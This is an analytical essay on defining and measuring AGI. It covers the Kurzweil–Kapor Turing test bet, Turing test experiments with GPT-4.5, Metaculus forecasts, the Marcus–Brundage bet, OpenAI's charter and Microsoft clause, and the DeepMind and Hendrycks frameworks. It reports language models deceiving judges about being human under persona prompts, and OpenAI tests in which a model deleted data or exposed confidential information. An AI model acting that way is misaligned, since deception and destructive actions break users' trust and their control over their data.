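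Kurzweil's case rests on exponential trends. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, he expected brain-scanning resolution and data to keep doubling about every year. He expected researchers would then have the hardware and software to emulate human intelligence fully by the end of the 2020s. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) calls Kapor's essay a good statement of the classic objections and complains that the "mere hundred trillion connections" in his own brain limit how much he can read and whom he can talk to.

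The systems that now come closest to passing are large language models, which learned from text rather than being built from brain scans. If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about the date but largely wrong about the method. The models also challenge Kapor's position, because they can talk convincingly about bodily and emotional experience without having lived a human life.

Critics, including IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, have found many of Kurzweil's forecasts hard to pin down, but his Turing test forecast has a date and a pass mark. When Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, announced in 2014 that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had passed the test, Kurzweil did not accept this as a win, though a looser reading of the terms would have helped him.

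In September 2026 he still stood by 2029, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* on the Hungarian news page ma.hu. He also expects people to merge with AI by 2045 and become up to a million times more intelligent. In September 2025, other forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85 percent chance that a machine would pass under these rules in time for him to win the bet.

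### GPT-4.5 and the five-minute test

The best-known claim that a machine has passed comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online participants, and randomly assigned them to be judges or human competitors. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once on a split screen for five minutes, then said which was the person. Across 1,023 games, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 percent, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent.

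GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 got those scores with a "persona prompt", an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and slang. When the researchers told the models only that they were taking part in a Turing test, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36 percent and LLaMa-3.1's to 38 percent.

All of these results except ELIZA's meet Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70 percent of the time. Judges were right about GPT-4.5 27 percent of the time with the persona and 64 percent without it. But ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's own words into questions, missed the mark by only seven points, which suggests that fooling an average judge for five minutes is not very hard.

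The wager's test is much harder, and the 2025 experiment met only some of its conditions:

| Condition | Kurzweil–Kapor wager | 2025 experiment | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Text chat | Text chat | Yes |
| Invented life story | Allowed | GPT-4.5 played a character | Yes |
| Human competitors | Three, all strangers to the judges | One in each game | In part |
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes for both candidates together | No |
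| Judges | Three, whom the committee selects | Students and paid online participants | No |
| Pass mark | Fool two of three judges and rank level with or above two of three people | Judges pick the machine at least as often as the person | No |
| Supervision | A committee with both sides on it | The researchers | No |

The shorter time is probably the most important difference. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Jones and Bergen gave 205 new participants fifteen minutes for each game. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. LLaMa-3.1 did as well as before, so the extra ten minutes don't seem to have helped judges much against it. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, but these are different models, so the longer conversation may not be the reason. Both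 experiments gave judges far less than two hours with each candidate, enough time to return to old answers and look for contradictions.

The choice of judges may matter nearly as much. Most judges in the experiments made small talk, and they tended to take typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. The wager doesn't require expert judges, but Kapor's side has a say in choosing them and will presumably want people who know how to tell a machine from a person.

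In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that GPT-4.5 and the other models succeeded by making the kinds of mistakes people make, rather than by being intelligent, and that the test is "increasingly" a measure of humanlikeness. The effect of the persona prompt supports this, because it doubled GPT-4.5's score without improving the model's knowledge or reasoning. Bergen also observes that the models may be less good at working out for themselves what would make them seem human. That is arguably part of intelligence too, and here the researchers did it for them.

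### The Metaculus question

Metaculus collects forecasts from the public and combines them into a running estimate. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which Matthew Barnett posted in August 2020, asks for the date of the first single system that meets four conditions. A copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold has the full wording, which amounts to this:

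- The system passes a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine.
- With suitable robotic equipment and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90 percent on a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75 percent in every subject.
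- It solves at least 90 percent of the "interview-level" problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only its first answer to each.

The system must also be "unified" enough that it can, for example, explain its exam answers or report on its progress with the car. Developers therefore can't meet the conditions by bundling four specialized programs. Each task must be one that at least some humans can do, though not necessarily the same humans.

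The question can resolve through a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of Barnett and two experts he chooses. The developers' statement must address the four conditions, so it was not enough for OpenAI to announce an "AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

In 2020 the forecast date was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. By February 2025 Metaculus showed April 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from late 2026 to 2038. The estimate for Barnett's question then moved later, to October 2033 in October 2025. By March 2026 it was September 2032, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki. In early December 2026, when about 1,900 people had contributed, it was 15 April 2030, almost the same as 22 months earlier.

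Some of the steep fall after 2020 may come from a change in the question. Hendrycks and colleagues published APPS in 2021, so the condition that refers to it must be newer than the earliest forecasts.

80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict in one way and too lax in another. It requires robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system that could do most remote jobs might fail to build the car. But it doesn't test for carrying out long projects or having new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A Manifold question, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, raises the possibility that a rigid system that can't develop new abilities for itself would count. The few people who bet on it put the chance that the Metaculus question is too weak at 76 percent.

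Both complaints have become more serious. Leading systems can now handle exam questions and short programming problems at about the required level, so the date depends mostly on the model car and the two-hour conversation. Forecasters seem to have expected the car to take longest. In autumn 2025 they predicted that a machine would first pass a long, adversarial Turing test in April 2029, four and a half years before their date for all four conditions together. The Metaculus date may therefore be largely a forecast about robots, although people usually cite it as a forecast about intelligence.

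Precise wording has not produced agreement either. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters, used the same definition and gave it about a 28 percent chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety had thought much more about AI. Either could explain the difference.

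### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage that uses ten tasks instead of a conversation. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus had proposed most of the tasks in earlier essays. The two left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. They describe four of the tasks as within the reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do.

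| Human standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters |
| | Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
| | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
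| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases |
| | Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines for a user who isn't an expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction |
| | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays |
| | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries |
| | Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

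The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. Ten completely separate systems do not qualify, but developers may adapt a system to a task, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task can also count if AI could do it within those limits but nobody has tried. A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide the outcome. The judges have broad discretion and can take months.

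If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Both men have promised to donate their own amount whoever wins, so they are betting only over who picks the charities. In an ordinary bet at those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91 percent confident to break even, but here the odds are weaker evidence of either man's confidence. Other forecasters favored Marcus at first, giving him an 83 percent chance in January 2025 on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

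The judges have not yet ruled, but the proof task looks nearly done. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then translated it into formal language and verified it. The two men have since clarified that the task is to formalize all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using results already in formal libraries. A system that can formalize a new proof this difficult should be able to do most of them, though the task allows no failures.

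AI may also be close to passing the video game task. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments without written instructions, Astra scored 63 percent in the standard setup and almost 100 percent when it could keep its reasoning from one request to the next. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. But commercial video games are usually longer and faster than these puzzles, and the bet covers "almost any" game.

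Leading systems can also answer questions about films and novels and write obituaries, legal briefs and long programs. But they may not do so reliably enough to meet the terms of the bet, which allow no invented cases in the briefs and no bugs in the programs. Few human programmers could guarantee 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

A generous judge might therefore count seven tasks by late 2026: the six at the level of ordinary adults and experts, plus the proofs. A strict judge might count only two or three. Even on the generous count, Brundage still needs a book, a screenplay or a discovery. He could argue that the proposed Navier–Stokes proof is the discovery, which would make eight. Marcus could reply that settling a famous question doesn't amount to shifting a paradigm, and that the model that found the proof was not the one that did the other tasks. His first objection is stronger,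 because the rules don't require a single system.

Marcus has not changed his mind about AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the system impressive and sees it as a vindication, because it builds explicit symbolic models of the environments it explores, as he has urged for nearly a decade. But he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects Astra to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, Marcus responded by pointing to the ten tasks.

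### Can the loser blame the test?

Kapor would have little reason to object if a machine passed under the 2002 rules. In his essay, he treats the Turing test as a question of whether a computer can impersonate a person, and he argues that impersonation would take human qualities that machines lack. He could still say, as Bergen does, that the test measures humanlikeness, but he would then be abandoning that argument as well as conceding the bet.

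Kurzweil would have a better excuse if he lost, because his rules treat passing as a demonstration of human-level intelligence but don't treat failing as proof that a machine lacks it. A machine might fail because it knew too much, or because its developers had trained it to be honest. One commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* predicts that nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. The same commenter recalls a suggestion that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet by claiming victory because the machine wasn't "dumb enough". GPT-4.5's low score without the persona prompt shows that this is a real problem. The two men can change any rules that prove unfair or depart from what Turing intended, but only if both agree.

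Some researchers would reject any test that compares AI with people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* which argues that a focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes discussion of AGI, and that whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person is the wrong measure of progress. On this view, the result of the bet would mean little as a measure of progress, though it would still show which man made the better prediction.

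Marcus and Brundage agreed in writing that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, which makes it hard for Marcus to dismiss the test if he loses. They did not agree that success on only seven would be evidence against generality. One reader of the bet objected that the books, screenplays and discoveries demand substantially more than AGI and verge on superintelligence, since very few people could do any of them. Brundage could therefore lose and still reasonably say that machines had matched ordinary adults and most professionals by 2027, although he accepted those three tasks in advance.

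## OpenAI's definition by economic work and its announcement of an "AGI era"

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Nilsson's employment test, but it requires machines to do better than people, while Nilsson only required them to do jobs acceptably. For several years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In September 2026, a few months after the two companies dropped that condition, OpenAI's president said he thought the company had reached AGI.

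In the charter, OpenAI also promises that if another project that takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to predict AGI about two years ahead, so it needs a definition clear enough to make forecasts with.

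People who cite OpenAI's definition don't always mean this one. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on OpenAI's website, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. Fortune (2026) gave the definition as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work as well as humans or better. Requiring all such work is much stricter than requiring most of it, though matching humans is easier than outperforming them.

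### Autonomy, performance and value

"Highly autonomous" presumably means a system can work without a person directing each step. OpenAI could show this by giving a system a whole job for several weeks and counting how often somebody had to step in. The job would include deciding what to do next, noticing mistakes and knowing when to ask for help. Most benchmarks test little of this because their problems already specify what needs doing.

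A worker can need permission for some actions and still be autonomous. An accountant who needs a signature before making a large payment can still do the accounts alone, but one who gets so many figures wrong that a manager has to check them all can't. So if a company makes an AI system ask for approval, it matters whether the approvals are a formality or regularly catch errors.

"Outperform humans" calls for a comparison with people doing the same work under similar conditions. The charter leaves open whether these people are average workers or the best in their field, and whether speed and price count. Many customers would prefer a translation program that did slightly worse work than a professional but finished in a second and cost almost nothing. Grace and colleagues avoided this problem in their survey by asking about machines that work both better and more cheaply than people.

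"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest part of the definition to pin down, because it depends on how one adds up the work. Suppose that desk work takes 40 percent of an economy's working hours but earns 60 percent of its wages. A machine that beats people at all desk work and nothing else would outperform them at most work measured by wages, but not by hours. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, so a machine without a body could meet the definition only if desk work makes up more than half of the total work.

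The machine can also change the total. If it cuts the price of desk work to a tenth and people buy the same amount as before, desk work falls from 60 percent of the economy's value to about 13 percent. The machine would then no longer outperform humans at most economically valuable work, even though its abilities hadn't declined. Fixing the list of work and its prices as of some year, such as 2018, would avoid this, but the charter doesn't mention a year.

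Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, argues in the Australian magazine Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. A nanny is paid for childcare, for example, while a parent usually isn't. Johnson also asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence at all. One answer is that paid work is a sensible thing to look at because the charter is mainly about how AGI will affect people and who will benefit. But the definition is much harder to defend as an account of intelligence.

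### The contract with Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so the two companies needed to know where pre-AGI ended. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI.

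The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract took its definition from the charter but changed "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". On a literal reading, a large collection of specialized programs could satisfy the charter's definition but not the contract's.

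OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from disputing it. In 2023 they agreed on a financial threshold, according to a report in The Information that Willison quotes. AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than a share of all valuable work, but the companies could still have disputed whether a system had this ability, since OpenAI would not need to have earned the money yet.

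The profit threshold also measures something different from the charter's definition. OpenAI could make $100 billion from one hugely popular service that couldn't do most jobs, and machines that could do most jobs might never make it that much if its rivals sold equally good ones cheaply.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, so it had less to lose from a declaration. But revenue sharing would end when the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

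The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not reveal who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how it would define AGI. The Decoder also reported that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier. A panel can stop one company from deciding alone, but without criteria its members would have had to settle the same questions about "most" and "valuable" themselves.

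In a joint statement that Microsoft published on February 27, 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced a new deal under which its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended, as did *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026). Field added that there was no longer a panel and that OpenAI might never have to announce AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found the new principles OpenAI published that April less focused on AGI than its charter.

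### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with the words quoted in the title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

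When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The answer confirms Willison's and Field's reading of the April deal. It also means Brockman was expressing a personal belief, which OpenAI did not have to prove to anyone. If he had made a formal declaration in January, it would have gone to the panel.

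His main reason seems to have been that Astra can use a computer much as a person does. Earlier systems needed a purpose-built connector for each program, while Astra can often work directly with what is on the screen. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, Brockman said the real question was whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He also predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". The charter doesn't mention learning or public opinion.

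Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X three days after the release. He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more AI chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Nvidia had supplied the 100,000 chips used to train Astra (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). Huang had already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, and TechSpot (2026) commented that both times he sounded as if he was trying to sell chips. His agreement therefore adds little to Brockman's claim. OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spent the same day calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

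A week after the release, AGI Society reported that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. This seems fair, since Brockman mentioned several criteria but no pass mark for any of them. The society also warned against crediting Astra with the abilities of OpenAI's other models, such as the internal model that produced a proposed Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems", which might allow the company to count both models together, but Huang's claim was about Astra.

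Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but OpenAI's definition is based on economic work. A system could outperform people at most paid work and still fail at some things children find easy, since nobody pays for most of them.

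Johnson raised a more basic objection. She told Information Age that she did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. She finds "generally smarter than humans" no easier to measure. But if the claim can't be judged, it is as hard to reject as to accept, so her argument supports withholding a verdict. It also implies that OpenAI should choose a measure before announcing a result.

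Supporters of the claim sometimes reply that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. In Scientific American, a friend of the article's author argues that people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, and perhaps superhuman. This reply has some merit, as the history of chess shows, but it doesn't help OpenAI much here. The company set this standard itself, and Willison found the charter's wording unchanged since at least March 2019.

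### Astra's scores on work

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for several tests that resemble office work. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous leading model, and the Claude models are from its competitor Anthropic.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam (using a computer) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
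| AutomationBench (automating office work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 50.0% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 40.9% | 30.5% | 34.7% |

These results show progress, particularly in office automation, but OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison. The results therefore don't show whether Astra performs better or worse than a professional, who might not score 100 percent on the same tasks. The OSWorld figure also includes credit for partly finished tasks, though an employer may have little use for a form that is 70 percent complete, and it covers only tasks that work without an internet connection.

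OpenAI also has some evidence about autonomy from testing Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, including situations where it might delete data or expose confidential information. The rate of bad outcomes was 2.4 percent, compared with 22 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a business running thousands of such tasks would still want someone to check them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* page for business customers describes controls that can require a person's approval before consequential actions, and access for large organizations is off by default.

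OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes much closer to the charter's wording. It covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, and its headline score is the share of tasks on which a model's work beats or ties with a professional's. TechRepublic noted that the launch materials for Astra omitted GDPval, and called this odd given Brockman's claim. According to DevStyler, the earlier model GPT-5.4 had already scored 83 percent. OpenAI may have thought the benchmark was too nearly solved to be interesting, but GDPval results could have been the best evidence for the claim.

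OpenAI's models beat or tied with professionals on most GDPval tasks before Astra, but that isn't enough for AGI under OpenAI's definition, because a tie isn't outperforming and the tasks are only parts of jobs. Epoch AI describes the tasks in GDPval and two similar benchmarks as well defined and relatively self-contained. It concludes that high scores would suggest that people in digital professions will do less of the work by hand and delegate more of it to AI, not that AI can do those professions from end to end.

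AI systems have done much worse on longer projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. An AI system has to finish a project to the standard a client would expect from a commissioned professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8 percent of the projects, the highest rate at the time. The best system had managed 2.5 percent when the index came out. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 6.3 percent, although the slightly older GPT-5.4 had matched or beaten professionals on 83 percent of GDPval tasks.

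The center's results don't include Astra, which would probably do better than Fable 5 because it scores higher on both Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench. But even at twice Fable 5's rate, Astra would succeed on less than a third of the projects, all of which a person can do remotely. The evidence that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work is therefore weak, unless "work" means short desk tasks that someone else has already specified.

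### A marketing term or a vague destination

Shortly before the release, Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, Information Age reports. He also thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. Siegler took a similar view of Brockman's announcement and thought it distracted from more important news, such as the large role earlier models played in supervising Astra's training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI".

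Walsh agreed with Altman's description but doubted that the word was irrelevant to OpenAI, which in his view needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company was worth more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This financial motive is a good reason to discount its announcements, but not to conclude that they are false, because a company that really had built AGI would have the same motive to announce it.

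Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, responds to the charge that AGI is vague by arguing that a vague destination can still be a real place, and that the ambiguity grows as one gets nearer. Someone 300 miles from London can drive toward it without knowing exactly where the city begins, but at the outskirts the passengers may start to disagree about whether they have arrived. When every plausible version of AGI seemed decades away, it hardly mattered which one people meant. The definition matters more now because AI may already meet some versions and still be years from meeting others.

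Brockman's experience fits this. He told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had expected a single moment that everyone would agree was AGI, and that it hadn't happened that way. But Irving's argument works best if the definitions all describe roughly the same level of capability. If a machine can beat professionals at short desk tasks ten years before it can run a building site, "AGI" may cover a wide range of capabilities, and we would learn little about the rest of that range from knowing that AI had reached the low end.

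A vague definition of AGI is also less of a problem for choosing a research direction than for deciding when to act. Researchers could work toward AGI for years without agreeing on what it means. Microsoft and OpenAI could not divide up their rights without such an agreement, and they eventually took the term out of their deal. The promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing still depends on the term.

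## Scoring a machine against the range of human abilities

Under OpenAI's definition, a machine either is AGI or isn't, even if it beats professionals at short desk tasks but fails most long projects. Two groups of researchers have instead proposed profiles that compare a machine with people at each kind of task. One group, at Google DeepMind, sorts machines into levels. The other, led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, gives each machine a percentage score, with 100 percent meaning AGI.

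### DeepMind's levels

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate machines on two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a machine does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English writing only with that of people fluent in English. Generality is the range of non-physical tasks at which the machine reaches a given level of performance, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

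| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
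| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Levels of AGI" rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI", its level 1, because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics. A revision in September 2025 renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", and still listed no general system above level 1. Its examples were still chatbots from 2023, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2025.

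The levels put rival definitions on one scale. Morris and colleagues assign level 1 to Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI has already arrived, level 2 to most other definitions and level 4 to OpenAI's. Level 4 seems too high for OpenAI's definition, because a machine could outperform typical workers at most valuable work without reaching the 99th percentile. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, from a tool that a person fully controls to an independent agent, so a machine can be AGI without working unsupervised. They expect most concerns about existential risk to arise at levels 4 and 5, well above what most people would call AGI.

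The scheme doesn't specify which tasks count or how many of them a machine must do. Morris and colleagues say that a Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, but also that the required share will probably be very high. They add that a machine hasn't reached a level if someone can find tasks that people can typically do and it can't. A machine that beats the median professional at 80 percent of tasks and fails at the rest would meet the "most" standard but fail this last test.

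Aguilera Briones objects that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that DeepMind has no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing benchmarks. The generality axis is also crude, with only two values, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes several levels of generality instead.

Level 1 is also very broad, because it runs from the ability of an unskilled person to that of the middle of the skilled population. It can include both the chatbots of 2023 and much stronger systems. In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Todd still rated AI as Emerging, though he considered it expert-level at coding tasks that take several hours. He thought nearly everyone was still better than AI at running a project over several days, navigating visually, dealing with cheats and learning from long experience. GPT-6 Astra's skill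 at using a computer has since weakened the point about navigation, but AI's low success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index suggests AI was still far from Competent at long projects.

### A well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They compare AI with one person, whereas Nilsson's employment test compares it with the whole workforce. They call AI that meets their definition human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level AI", and they leave out physical skills.

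They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities to decide what such a person can do. Psychologists built the theory from more than a century of test results, using factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on other memory tests, but less reliably on puzzles, that is evidence of a distinct memory ability. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow ones, such as scanning a picture quickly, at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory, at least implicitly. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop it, and Gary Marcus are among the paper's co-authors.

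Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each a weight of 10 percent:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
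| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
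| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, each worth a set number of points. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. In one theory-of-mind question, Mary picks up a sealed can of moldy chips in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the machine has to say whether she is likely to know about the mold. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10.

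Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples instead of setting fixed questions. Testers check by hand whether a machine can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. Two testers may therefore reach different totals, and readers have to decide whose judgment is reasonable.

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Those three domains draw most directly on the huge amounts of text used to train language models.

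### Nine perfect domains and no memory

Let $s_i$ be a machine's score in domain $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ the weight of that domain. The total is

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i s_i,\qquad w_i=0.1.$$

A machine that is perfect in nine domains but has no long-term memory storage scores $9\times0.1\times1+0.1\times0=0.9$, or 90 percent, the same as a machine that scores 0.9 in every domain.

The two machines would perform very differently in a job. The first could read a contract, reason about it and draft a reply, but the next morning it wouldn't remember the client or its manager's corrections. The second would be slightly worse at everything but could learn the job. The total shows how much of the list each machine can do, but not that the first keeps no memory from one day to the next.

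Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, writing that a machine with a total of 90 percent and a zero for memory storage would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited it. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. People mostly quote the total anyway, as does the paper's abstract.

A measure of unevenness would help to separate the two machines. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose one based on the human range. If a machine scores $x_i$ on task $i$, and people average $\mu_i$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ (a measure of how much their scores vary), its standardized score is

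$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

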